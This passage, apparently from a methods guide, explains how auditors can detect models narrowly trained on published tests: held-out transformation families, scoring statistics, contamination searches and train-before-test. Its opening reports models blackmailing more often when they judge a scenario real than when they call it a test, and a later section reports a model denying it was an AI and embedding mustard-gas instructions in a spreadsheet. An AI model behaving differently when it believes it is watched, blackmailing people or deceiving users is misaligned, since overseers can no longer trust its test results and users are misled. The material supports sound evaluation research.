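Anthropic's original study contains some evidence that models behave differently when they identify a scenario as a test. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it called it a test. This is a correlation, and Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much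 the same whether or not they mention being tested.

Training on honeypots may make models more likely to remark that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. That version did no better than earlier models when asked directly to tell tests from real use. Anthropic found similar remarks in transcripts from Sonnet 4.5's training, mostly in exercises about high-stakes behaviour by agents.

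Anthropic removed the honeypot-like training for Claude Opus 4.5. The system card reports that an early version mentioned tests less often, but the rate had returned to about Sonnet 4.5's level by the end of training. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind a request also taught it to consider that the request might be a test. If so, training on advice conversations could also encourage test recognition.

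Anthropic also tried to measure how much recognising a test affected the models' behaviour. It recorded each model's internal activity on prompts describing a test and on prompts describing an ordinary conversation. It subtracted one from the other to find a pattern associated with being tested, then suppressed that pattern while the model responded. This moderately increased misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5. In Opus 4.5, it slightly increased blackmail and had no effect on the sabotage and framing tests. Suppressing random patterns sometimes had similar effects in other evaluations, so part of any change may come from disturbing the model. Anthropic no longer uses the honeypots as its main evidence about this risk.

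The results of Kutasov and colleagues rule out one simple version of the objection, that training on test-like scenarios taught the model to recognise tests of every kind and behave well in them. If it had, the model's audit results should have improved too, and they did not. The model could still have learned to recognise honeypots in particular. The advice-trained model did better on the audits, but this result is harder to interpret because the audits are also tests, and that model may have become better at recognising them.

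OpenAI acknowledges that its midtraining experiment did not control for test recognition. Documents about AI safety could make a model more likely to recognize tests, which might explain why even documents about harmful AIs improved some scores.

Jagadeesh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the objection. Sixteen of their 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic or similar sources, and the trained model did better on 14 of them. The average improvement on those 16 was only 3.6 points, compared with an implied average of about 11.5 on the other 37. Test recognition could account for some of that gap, but so could differences in what the evaluations measure and how much room they leave for improvement.

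Outside auditors rarely have access to real conversations. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a check for auditors who have that access. Researchers run real tasks and test scenarios through the same software, then ask the model which ones were tests. This measures whether the model can tell them apart, but not whether it behaves differently when it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

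## How to build and score held-out transformation families

To measure a family gap, an auditor needs transformations that the developer has not prepared for and a scoring method that can distinguish narrow training from chance. HaikuBot, which must write only one haiku even when asked for three, can serve as the example.

### Collecting candidate families

The auditor first lists many more transformation families than the test will use, drawing them from independent sources, because auditors who all work from one published list will all miss the families it omits.

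Published catalogues are the easiest source of transformations, but developers can read them too, so the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues gathered from 44 papers are most useful as a record of what to leave out. Linguistics is a more systematic source. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) breaks paraphrasing down into types of linguistic change, and an auditor can check which of these types no published test includes. Auditors can also draw on support emails and transcripts of spoken requests, which show what people actually send.

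People can also write new wordings from scratch. *State of What Art?* (2024) used instructions that people had written after the tested models were trained, so those wordings could not have leaked into training. The models were about as inconsistent on them as on machine-written paraphrases.

For HaikuBot, the list might include a request inside a forwarded email, a request that switches language halfway, a dictated request with false starts, and a request for "5-7-5 poems" that doesn't use the word haiku.

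### Grouping near-duplicates and splitting by family

Many candidate transformations are variants of one another. At least ten entries in the catalogue of Cho and colleagues are forms of synonym substitution. One changes any word, another only nouns, and another only words in the first part of a two-part question. Cho and colleagues list them separately because they may expose different faults. An auditor should usually group them into one family, because a developer who trained a model on one has probably prepared it for the rest.

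The auditor can group candidate families by how they work, then check the groups against test results. If two families make the same reference models fail on the same requests, they probably belong together. The overlap score used for image corruptions is a stricter check but requires training small models. If a group contains a listed family, the auditor removes the whole group from the held-out set.

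The auditor then holds out whole families rather than single requests. Suppose an auditor pools 1,000 altered requests from ten families and holds out 200 at random. All ten families appear in both sets, so a developer who trains on the other 800 requests has practised every kind of alteration in the test. This split can expose memorised requests but not family contamination. Splitting by family would instead hold out two entire families.

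The auditor should use some held-out families only to try out the procedure, to avoid adjusting the final test to fit its own results. Others can stay in reserve to replace families that leak.

### Checking that the correct response stays the same

An altered request must still ask for the same thing, and the rule must still require the same response. The number of changed words doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. In one of Wahle's examples, deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the meaning, while "Avoid procrastination" means the same as "Stop postponing what you seek to do" but shares no words with it.

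The second check can catch problems that the first misses. If a request for three haiku is spread over three messages, the bot may answer each message with one haiku, which gives the user three poems without breaking any rule. When the request is in a forwarded email, the user has to say that they want the bot to carry it out. Otherwise the bot could reasonably treat the email as something to read, not as an instruction.

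In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typos, paraphrases and other alterations to standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They accepted an alteration if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed nothing needed to reach it. A language model checked 100 examples of each alteration on each test. Three experts also checked 35 examples of each of the riskiest alterations, such as typos and deleted words. Overall, 99.8% of the examples kept all the crucial information.

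Other transformation tools are less reliable. Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms in the study by Cho and colleagues. In one case, a program that misspells words changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Rerunning a test doesn't weed out these mistakes, because the request is still faulty each time. When Cho and colleagues repeated failed tests until they had ten results for each, 46% of the false alarms due to faulty transformations failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults.

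The people or models checking the requests should finish before the model under test responds, so that its answers can't influence which ones they reject.

### Matching difficulty

Held-out requests might be harder than listed ones for every model, so the auditor needs reference models that were not trained on the listed families. A model released before the list was published can't have been deliberately trained on it, but it may be weaker than the model under test. If a model's training data is public, the auditor can search it for the listed families. An auditor with enough money can also tune an open model without them. No reference is perfect, and using several reduces the risk that one model's oddities distort the comparison of difficulty between held-out and listed requests.

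The auditor then adjusts the strength of each new transformation. Suppose the reference models comply with 88% of listed requests. On forwarded emails, they comply with 94% when the email is short, 88% when it has two earlier replies attached and 70% when it has ten. The auditor would use the version with two replies, since its compliance rate matches the rate for listed requests. Some transformations are easier to adjust than others. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos, but less predictably as they added spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt.

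It is rarely possible to match the difficulty of every family exactly. Mintun and colleagues matched only the average difficulty of their new image corruptions, and an ordinary network's error rate on the ten types ranged from 32% to 85%. An auditor can correct for any remaining difference by taking the tested model's gap between listed and held-out requests and subtracting the reference models' gap. If the tested model complies with 92% of listed requests and 74% of held-out ones, and the reference models comply with 88% and 85%, the corrected gap is 18 − 3 = 15 points.

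The auditor must match held-out families to the listed ones without using the results of the model under test. If the auditor weakened each held-out family until that model passed it as often as the listed ones, the gap in pass rates would be zero by construction.

Machine-written paraphrases carry the opposite risk. Romanou and colleagues found that these paraphrases barely lowered most models' accuracy, and suggest that a language model may make a question easier by rewriting it in standard language. Including some paraphrases written by people guards against this.

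### Fixing the scoring before the test

Before testing starts, the auditor writes down the rubric, the grader, the number of responses per request, the weight of each family and the grounds for excluding an item, because small choices made afterwards can change the result. If compliance rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across ten families, dropping the two lowest-scoring families as "unrepresentative" would typically raise the average by about 5 points.

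*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a preregistered analysis of whether instructions such as a demand for deep thinking lengthen a model's reasoning because of their meaning or their exact words. Every paraphrase of three such instructions lengthened the reasoning on every model tested, while control text of the same length changed it by no more than 5%. If forwarded emails lower compliance in an audit, the auditor can likewise add the same amount of neutral text instead to see whether length alone is responsible.

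Graders need the same planning. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed how three judge models rated the safety of 141 responses. Differences that involved the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance. Messing projected that using three judges and three sets of instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much would improve on that by only another 5%. A small pilot can show an auditor whether to spend money on more judges or more families.

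The auditor should also report every family's result, because the average can hide large differences. Romanou and colleagues sorted their alterations into four groups and measured how far the most damaging alteration in each group lowered accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 (points lost) | GPT-5 (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to words, such as typos | 6.5 | 9.3 |
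| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Average | 2.6 | 5.1 |

GPT-5 handled extra characters better than Claude Opus 4.5 but handled paraphrases far worse. Judged only by the average, GPT-5 looks about twice as fragile.

### Why the number of families matters more than the number of prompts

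Suppose an auditor tests *k* held-out families with *m* requests each. The variance of the average compliance rate is:

Var(average) = σ_b² / *k* + σ_w² / (*km*)

Here σ_b is the between-family standard deviation of true compliance rates, and σ_w is the within-family standard deviation of single responses around their own family's rate.

Adding requests shrinks only the second term. If σ_b is 15 points, the standard error with six families is at least 15/√6, or 6.1 points, however many requests the auditor sends. Using sixty families lowers that minimum to 15/√60, or 1.9 points. The table shows the full standard error for a model with an average compliance rate of 80%, which makes σ_w about 37 points.

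| Families | Requests per family | Total requests | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 2.0 |

Spreading 600 requests over 60 families gives a much better estimate than sending 6,000 requests from six.

Fifteen points is a plausible value for σ_b. The 36 relations that Cho and colleagues tested had failure rates from 0% to 80%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, or 9 without the most extreme relation. But those relations covered several tasks and their failures included false alarms, so an auditor should estimate σ_b for the rule in question.

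Survey statisticians describe the same problem with the design effect, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, discuss in a review of how to analyse tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between families. With six families of 100 requests, ρ is about 0.14 and the design effect about 15. The 600 requests are then worth only about 40 independent ones.

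Treating related questions as independent makes results look much more precise than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage.

Repeating the same request helps even less than adding requests. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which collecting 20 responses per item instead of one raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a similar coefficient of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, for safety scores from four benchmarks, each run in four software setups. The researchers projected 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight setups.

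The variance formula holds only if each family has its own requests. An auditor who alters the same *m* requests in every family can compare families more fairly, but the choice of requests then adds a variance term that shrinks only as *m* grows. If the listed families also use these requests, much of that term cancels out of the family gap. Messing's fuller formula divides each source of variance by the number of requests, wordings or judges sampled.

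The standard error is also unreliable when there are few families. Didenko and colleagues report that the usual methods are commonly held to need at least about 50 groups, and that with fewer, the estimated error tends to be too small. With six families, a 95% interval should multiply the standard error by about 2.57 instead of 1.96, which gives roughly 16 points either way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

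The invented audit in the first section had an 18-point gap but only two held-out families. If σ_b is 15 points, the choice of families alone gives that gap a standard error of 10.6 points. Two other families might easily have shown no gap.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to transformation families. The compliance rate on the held-out families is an estimate for a wider population, so its margin of error has to include the families that the auditor didn't pick. The rate on the listed families needs no such allowance, because it describes a fixed set and the auditor tests all of it.

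### What a clean result can rule out

Sometimes a model passes every held-out family. Suppose that a share *q* of all families would make it fail. The chance that *k* randomly drawn families all pass is then (1 − *q*)^*k*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper limit:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Families drawn, all passed | Upper limit on the share of failing families |
|---|---|
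| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Ten clean results are therefore compatible with failure on a quarter of all families.

The limit also depends on how well the auditor can tell a pass from a failure, and more requests per family make that judgment more reliable. Suppose a model passes a family if it complies with at least 90% of the requests. A model whose true compliance rate is 80% would pass 38% of the time with ten requests, but less than 1% of the time with 100.

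Drawing families at random requires a list of every family in the population and a known chance of selection for each. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) gives the standard example, in which researchers draw 100 groups at random from a population of 1,000. Auditors rarely have such a list, and its length would depend on whether they count synonym substitution as one family or ten. A developer could build a rough list by classifying the alterations in a sample of real conversations, but an outsider usually can't.

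An outsider can still group its own candidate transformations into families and draw from those families at random. If it draws 20 of 80 families, the result supports a claim about those 80. The evaluator still has to judge separately whether the 80 resemble what users do, so the candidates should come from independent sources.

### Petri, SURF and the value of a second method

A 2026 audit of models against Claude's constitution shows how much one method can miss. Researchers broke the constitution into 205 testable statements and first used Petri, a tool in which one model acts as an auditor and tries to get the target model to violate the constitution. Conversations could last up to 30 turns and include simulated tools. They then ran a second tool, SURF, on the 55 highest-priority statements.

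Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built SURF to search for failures without a scenario to start from. It uses a long list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five attributes each, the target responds, and a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rule. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute *a* a weight:

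*w*(*a*) = the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that used *a*

Attributes with higher weights appear more often in the next round. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each search settles on different combinations.

In the audit, the two tools gave different pictures of four Claude models:

| Model | Petri: conversations with a confirmed violation (%) | SURF: confirmed violations |
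|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3 | 101 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 93 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9 | 88 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0 | 106 |

Sonnet 4.6 had the best Petri result and the most SURF violations. Most of the SURF violations in the three newer models involved made-up information, which was not among the main problems found with Petri. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.5 to calculate a ratio of immune cells from a study but supplied no data, and the model invented precise percentages.

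Petri found failures that SURF would have been unlikely to find, because SURF sends single prompts. In one, Opus 4.6 was playing a customer-service worker and denied being an AI five times, admitting it only when the user threatened to close the account. Anthropic's own tests found another kind of failure, in which Opus 4.6 put instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet while operating a graphical interface.

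SURF concentrates on whatever fails most reliably, so its violation counts, such as the 106 from one search, are poor estimates of how often users would encounter a violation. The Petri results are noisy because the researchers didn't repeat the runs for each statement. The comparison is good evidence that each method misses some failures, but weak evidence about which model is safer.

Searching the target model is a good way to find held-out families that break it, but including these families in the average would bias the compliance rate downwards. The auditor should report them separately, or find families by searching a reference model instead.

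An auditor who uses two independent methods can also roughly estimate how many failing families both missed. If one method finds 12, the other finds 10, and four appear in both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The auditor has found 18, so about 12 remain. This estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious failures.

### Are held-out families realistic and fair?

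If an auditor uses the results to predict harm in ordinary use, each family should come with real examples or a plausibility rating, and common families should count for more. Otherwise, a developer might reasonably object that nobody would send some of these requests. An artificial family can still show whether a model learned the rule or only the listed alterations, just as corruptions that are rare in real photographs exposed narrow training in image networks. The auditor should report which purpose each family serves.

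Automated searches can produce strange prompts, so Murray and colleagues told SURF's judge to prefer realistic ones. They also reworded each of the top prompts from nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version. The failure rate dropped only slightly, so most of these failures did not depend on one odd phrasing.

It is fair to judge developers on transformations they had no chance to prepare for, because they published the rule and it still applies when a user forwards an email. But developers can fairly demand that the published text settle the correct response. If careful readers disagree about what HaikuBot should do with a particular request, that request tests the wording of the spec and doesn't belong in the compliance rate. The reference models provide another check on fairness, since a family that all of them fail may be close to impossible.

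Developers have more reason to complain if an auditor picks families after seeing where their model fails. To guard against this, the auditor can fix the selection method in advance, as Mintun and colleagues did, and give a third party a dated copy of the families, the matching results and the scoring plan before the first test.

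## How to tell whether a model was trained on a published family

When an auditor finds a family gap, the developer may have trained on the published test requests, on the published transformations, or on neither. An auditor with access to the training data can search it for copies of the requests. Training on a transformation may leave no copies, so the auditor has to look for evidence in how the model performs.

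New requests help to separate these explanations. Suppose a published test adds typos to 500 requests. The auditor adds the same kind of typos to 500 new requests, and alters another 500 by a held-out method of matched difficulty. The table shows three invented results, as compliance rates in per cent:

| Published requests with typos | New requests with typos | New requests, held-out family | Likeliest explanation |
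|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 79 | 78 | Item contamination |
| 96 | 95 | 78 | Family contamination |
| 96 | 95 | 94 | Broad compliance |

The middle row is less clear-cut than it looks because training on leaked items can also improve a model's performance on new items of the same type, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with rewritten reasoning problems.

### Searching training data for test items

The simplest search is for shared runs of text. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated a run of 13 shared words as contamination, and for GPT-4 it used 50 shared characters. The original HaikuBot request has 13 words, so the GPT-3 rule would catch a verbatim copy but miss a copy with a typo in any word. It would also miss the paraphrase, which shares a run of only four words with the original ("haiku for my partner").

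In an embedding search, the auditor uses an embedding model to turn each item into a list of numbers, then compares the lists to find training items close in meaning to a test item. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The auditor has to choose a cut-off above which two items count as a match. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that no single cut-off suited every school subject. A cut-off of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, and 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

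For each test item, the LLM decontaminator uses an embedding search to retrieve the most similar training items, then has a strong language model judge whether any of them is a rewording. Its developers compared it with other methods on pairs of exam questions, half of which were rewordings. A search for ten-word overlaps found none of the reworded pairs. An embedding model trained mainly on English did well on English rewordings but missed nearly all the Chinese translations. The LLM decontaminator scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on both, where 1 is perfect.

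Yang and colleagues also measured how much a model could gain from the copies that overlap searches miss. They trained small models on reworded versions of three public tests:

| Test | Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

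GPT-4, a far stronger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. These gains come from training deliberately and repeatedly on an entire test, so they are closer to an upper limit than to the effect of an accidental leak. But accidental leaks do occur. The LLM decontaminator found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model.

Later work suggests that the usual filters still miss most such material. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the published filters for GPT-3, GPT-4, Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with some standard alternatives, to the equivalent programming problems they had found in Olmo 3's training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these problems. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the equivalents for the harder programming test and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

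Some developers now combine several methods of searching for test items in their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarities in meaning.

A developer who wants to hide contamination can make it harder to detect. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained models on reworded test questions and raised accuracy on those questions by up to 15 percentage points on average. The LLM decontaminator caught over 97% of ordinary rewordings but at most about half of heavily rewritten ones. Training on the heavily rewritten questions still raised scores, though by less. A search that finds no contamination is therefore good evidence that a careful developer's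 model is clean, but weaker evidence if the developer is dishonest.

### What an outsider can use

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can apply these searches only to a few open models such as Olmo 3. Other methods need less access:

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Search for shared words or characters | Training data |
| Embedding search, with or without a language model as judge | Training data |
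| Influence functions, which estimate how much each training item affected a response | Training data and the model's internal weights |
| Check for unusually high probabilities on a test item's words | The probabilities the model gives to words |
| Ask the model to complete a test item from its opening words | Responses |
| Compare scores on original and reworded items | Responses |
| Compare family gaps | Responses, held-out families and a reference model |

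A model may pass the completion check on a well-known question without having trained on the test, and a model that trained on a rewording will usually fail to complete the original. Methods based on probabilities also tend to miss reworded items. Dekoninck and colleagues set four such methods to wrongly flag 1% of clean items. The best one identified 21% of the items that the model had seen verbatim five times, but none identified more than 1.6% of the items that the model had seen only in reworded form, barely above the 1% expected from guessing.

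In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) gave two small models about 600 school science questions, both in their original wording and as paraphrased by the other model. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower on the paraphrases. The models could have memorised the original questions, but they could also be sensitive to wording in general, or the paraphrases could be bad. Manual checks found some paraphrases that had added or lost information. The study had no comparison model known not to have seen the questions.

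A contaminated model may also show no drop at all. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, trained three models on ordinary instructions mixed with leaked test questions, and trained clean copies on the ordinary instructions alone. The results for Mistral 7B, with each leaked question repeated three times, were:

| Test questions | TruthfulQA, clean (%) | TruthfulQA, contaminated (%) | MMLU, clean (%) | MMLU, contaminated (%) |
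|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | 28.7 | 97.6 | 45.1 | 89.2 |
| Paraphrases of leaked questions | 24.9 | 97.1 | 43.4 | 87.5 |
| Other questions from the same test | 26.9 | 86.1 | 40.6 | 47.5 |

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the contaminated model did almost as well on paraphrases as on the leaked wording. An auditor who compared only those two scores would have missed the contamination. A lower score on paraphrases is a reason to suspect that a model was trained on the test items, but a similar score doesn't rule that out.

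### Why no copied item need exist

In the last row of the table, the contaminated model gained 59 points on TruthfulQA questions that were not in its training data. It gained only 7 on MMLU, perhaps because training on a law question helps little with a chemistry question. Searching the training data for those test questions would have found nothing, even though training had raised the model's scores on them.

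A developer can also prepare a model for a test using text that does not closely resemble it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by similarity to benchmark examples and uses the ranking to choose training data. The top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to those examples, so a search with a cut-off of 0.8 would miss them.

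Counting the texts that resemble a test can also lead an auditor to suspect the wrong training set. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test, and its accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%. When they trained it instead on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to MuSR problems, none of which was an equivalent problem, accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%.

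A transformation family is even harder to search for, because requests with added typos look like ordinary user text. Someone with full access could look for the program that added the typos, or for clean and altered versions of the same request. People without that access have to compare scores.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control test from the same field beside each main test, because a gain on only the main test suggests narrow learning. Their own controls show that this comparison can mislead. After the MuSR training, the control score stayed at about 28%, but random guessing would give 24%, so the control might have missed a real improvement. After training on reworded MBPP problems, the score on the control, HumanEval, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the control would not have exposed the contamination.

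### Comparing the gaps of two models

A held-out family can act as the control for a listed one. To allow for differences in difficulty, the auditor again subtracts a reference model's gap from the suspect's. Suppose two models have these compliance rates:

| Model | Listed families (%) | Held-out families (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 96 | 78 | 18 |
| Reference | 84 | 80 | 4 |

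The excess gap is:

(96 − 78) − (84 − 80) = 14 points.

The suspect is 12 points better on the listed families and 2 points worse on the held-out ones. This is what an auditor would expect if the developer had trained on the list and learned little that carried over. The calculation assumes that the suspect would otherwise have had the same gap as the reference, and several things could make that false:

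- The suspect may have a weakness that has nothing to do with the list, such as poor handling of mixed languages. The auditor should check whether the excess comes from one or two held-out families or from most of them.
- The suspect's ordinary training data may happen to contain many typos and slang messages.
- The developer may have chosen among versions by their public test scores without training any of them on the listed families.
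- The published requests themselves may have leaked. New requests in the listed families would help to test this.
- Gaps may vary with overall ability, so the auditor needs at least one reference about as capable as the suspect.

The reference may also have trained on the list, in which case the excess gap will be too small.

An excess gap can also arise by chance. Suppose the auditor sends each model 400 listed requests and 400 held-out requests from ten families, and the difference between the two models' true compliance rates has a standard deviation of 10 points across held-out families. The standard error of the excess gap is then about 4.8 points, so an excess gap of 14 points would be hard to attribute to chance. If the 400 held-out requests came from only two families, the standard error would be about 7.9 points.

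### Versions from before and after publication

Earlier versions of the suspect are often the best references, because they share much of its design and training. Suppose the auditor published its list in June and tests three versions of the model:

| Version | Listed families (%) | Held-out families (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 81 | 75 | 6 |
| April | 84 | 77 | 7 |
| September | 96 | 78 | 18 |

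Between April and September, compliance rose by 12 points on the listed families and by 1 point on the held-out ones. If the gap between them was already 18 points in January, that would suggest that the model had always been bad at the held-out families and that the list did not cause the gap.

The September version may differ in many other ways, so the auditor should also track another developer's models over the same months. If their gaps grew by as much, the cause may be common to the industry, such as a new training set or widespread use of the list. The date training ended matters more than the release date. Developers withdraw old versions, so an auditor who waits too long may have nothing to compare.

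*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) divided 56 language models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Both tests had been public for about two years or more by that date. Developers can start preparing for a test long after its publication, so a before-and-after comparison that covers only a few months could miss the change.

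### Train-before-test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that developers of the newer models had made more use of their knowledge of the tests during training. They call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as misconduct, since it need not involve any test questions. To check, they gave every model the same amount of training on each task before testing it. The newer models' advantage disappeared, which suggests it had come from earlier training for the task.

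Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) developed this into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, giving each model the same training for a benchmark before comparing them. Benchmarks often disagree about which models are better, and this training brought their rankings closer together. Without it, the average Kendall's τ between the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks was 0.52. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, 0.52 means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs.

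The method needs suitable practice material, which many tests lack, and the choice of material can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on four different sets of 1,000 examples. Its score on MATH500, a mathematics test, varied by more than 16 points depending on the set.

A proposed reinforcement learning version needs no training set. It first trains the model repeatedly on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then trains the model on the test questions without their answers. The model produces 32 responses to each question, and training rewards those that agree with the most common answer. MATH500 scores varied by less than one point across different choices of that first question.

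The method involves training on the test's own questions, which could cause the problem it is meant to address. Wang and Heckel checked for this by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were almost equal.

The practice removed much of the apparent advantage of models with extra training in mathematics. In one comparison on MATH500, a plain Llama model scored 0.6% and a version trained for mathematics scored 50.0%. After practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, which narrowed the gap from 49 points to about 6. Models trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, still kept a consistent lead.

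The first stage is sometimes essential. On a test of medical diagnosis, a model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because it was rewarded for agreement alone. In one trial, the full method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while practice on a conventional training set took 32 times as long. Wang and Heckel note that majority voting doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where correct answers can differ.

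This method would also work badly for behaviour rules. If HaikuBot wrote three haiku in 20 of its 32 responses, the reward would make it break the rule more often. Even with a better reward, equal practice would change the behaviour that an auditor wants to measure. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend ordinary testing to measure a model's performance as released, and train-before-test to measure what it can achieve after adaptation.

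An auditor without access to the suspect's weights can still use the idea by training only the reference model. Suppose training on the listed families raises the reference model's score from 84% to 95% on those families but only from 80% to 81% on the held-out ones. This would show that such training can produce a pattern like the suspect's. If both scores rose to 95%, training on the list would be a poor explanation for the suspect's gap.

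### A study of ten safety classifiers

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten classifiers that decide which requests to a language model to refuse, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests this 57.2-point gap may reflect overfitting or contamination.

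But the two sets differed in more than whether they had been published. Refusal was the correct decision for 135 of the 145 new prompts (93%), compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones (62%). A classifier that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one without having trained on either.

Young also reports each classifier's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which makes it possible to estimate how well it did on only the prompts it should have refused. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts:

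| Classifier | Reported gap, all prompts (points) | Correctly refused, public (%) | Correctly refused, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

LlamaGuard-3-8B did about equally badly on harmful prompts from both sets, so the different mix of prompts explains nearly all of its reported gap. Qwen3Guard-8B's fall is just as large on harmful prompts alone, so the mix does not explain it.

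That drop still isn't evidence of training on the public prompts. Young wrote the new prompts to be harder to recognise as harmful, and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. Other strong classifiers also did much worse on them. Qwen3Guard-8B's excess gap is 11.6 points with WildGuard-7B as the reference and 19.3 points with IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B. Nobody has shown that either reference is free of contamination. There are also only 145 new prompts, so each score on them has a margin of error of about 8 points.

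Young accepts that the study cannot prove contamination, and that a change in the type of prompt or real differences in ability could explain the gaps. Still, someone who chose Qwen3Guard-8B for its 91% on public prompts would have badly misjudged how it handles this other kind of harmful request. To find out whether training on the public sets was the cause, a researcher would need new prompts in the same style and mix as the public ones, and ideally a version of the classifier from before those sets came out.

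## Hidden and rotating audit sets

A developer cannot easily train on the part of a test that an auditor keeps secret. That part becomes less secret with use, so the auditor also has to replace its contents from time to time. Replacing the requests has a different effect from replacing the transformation families.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

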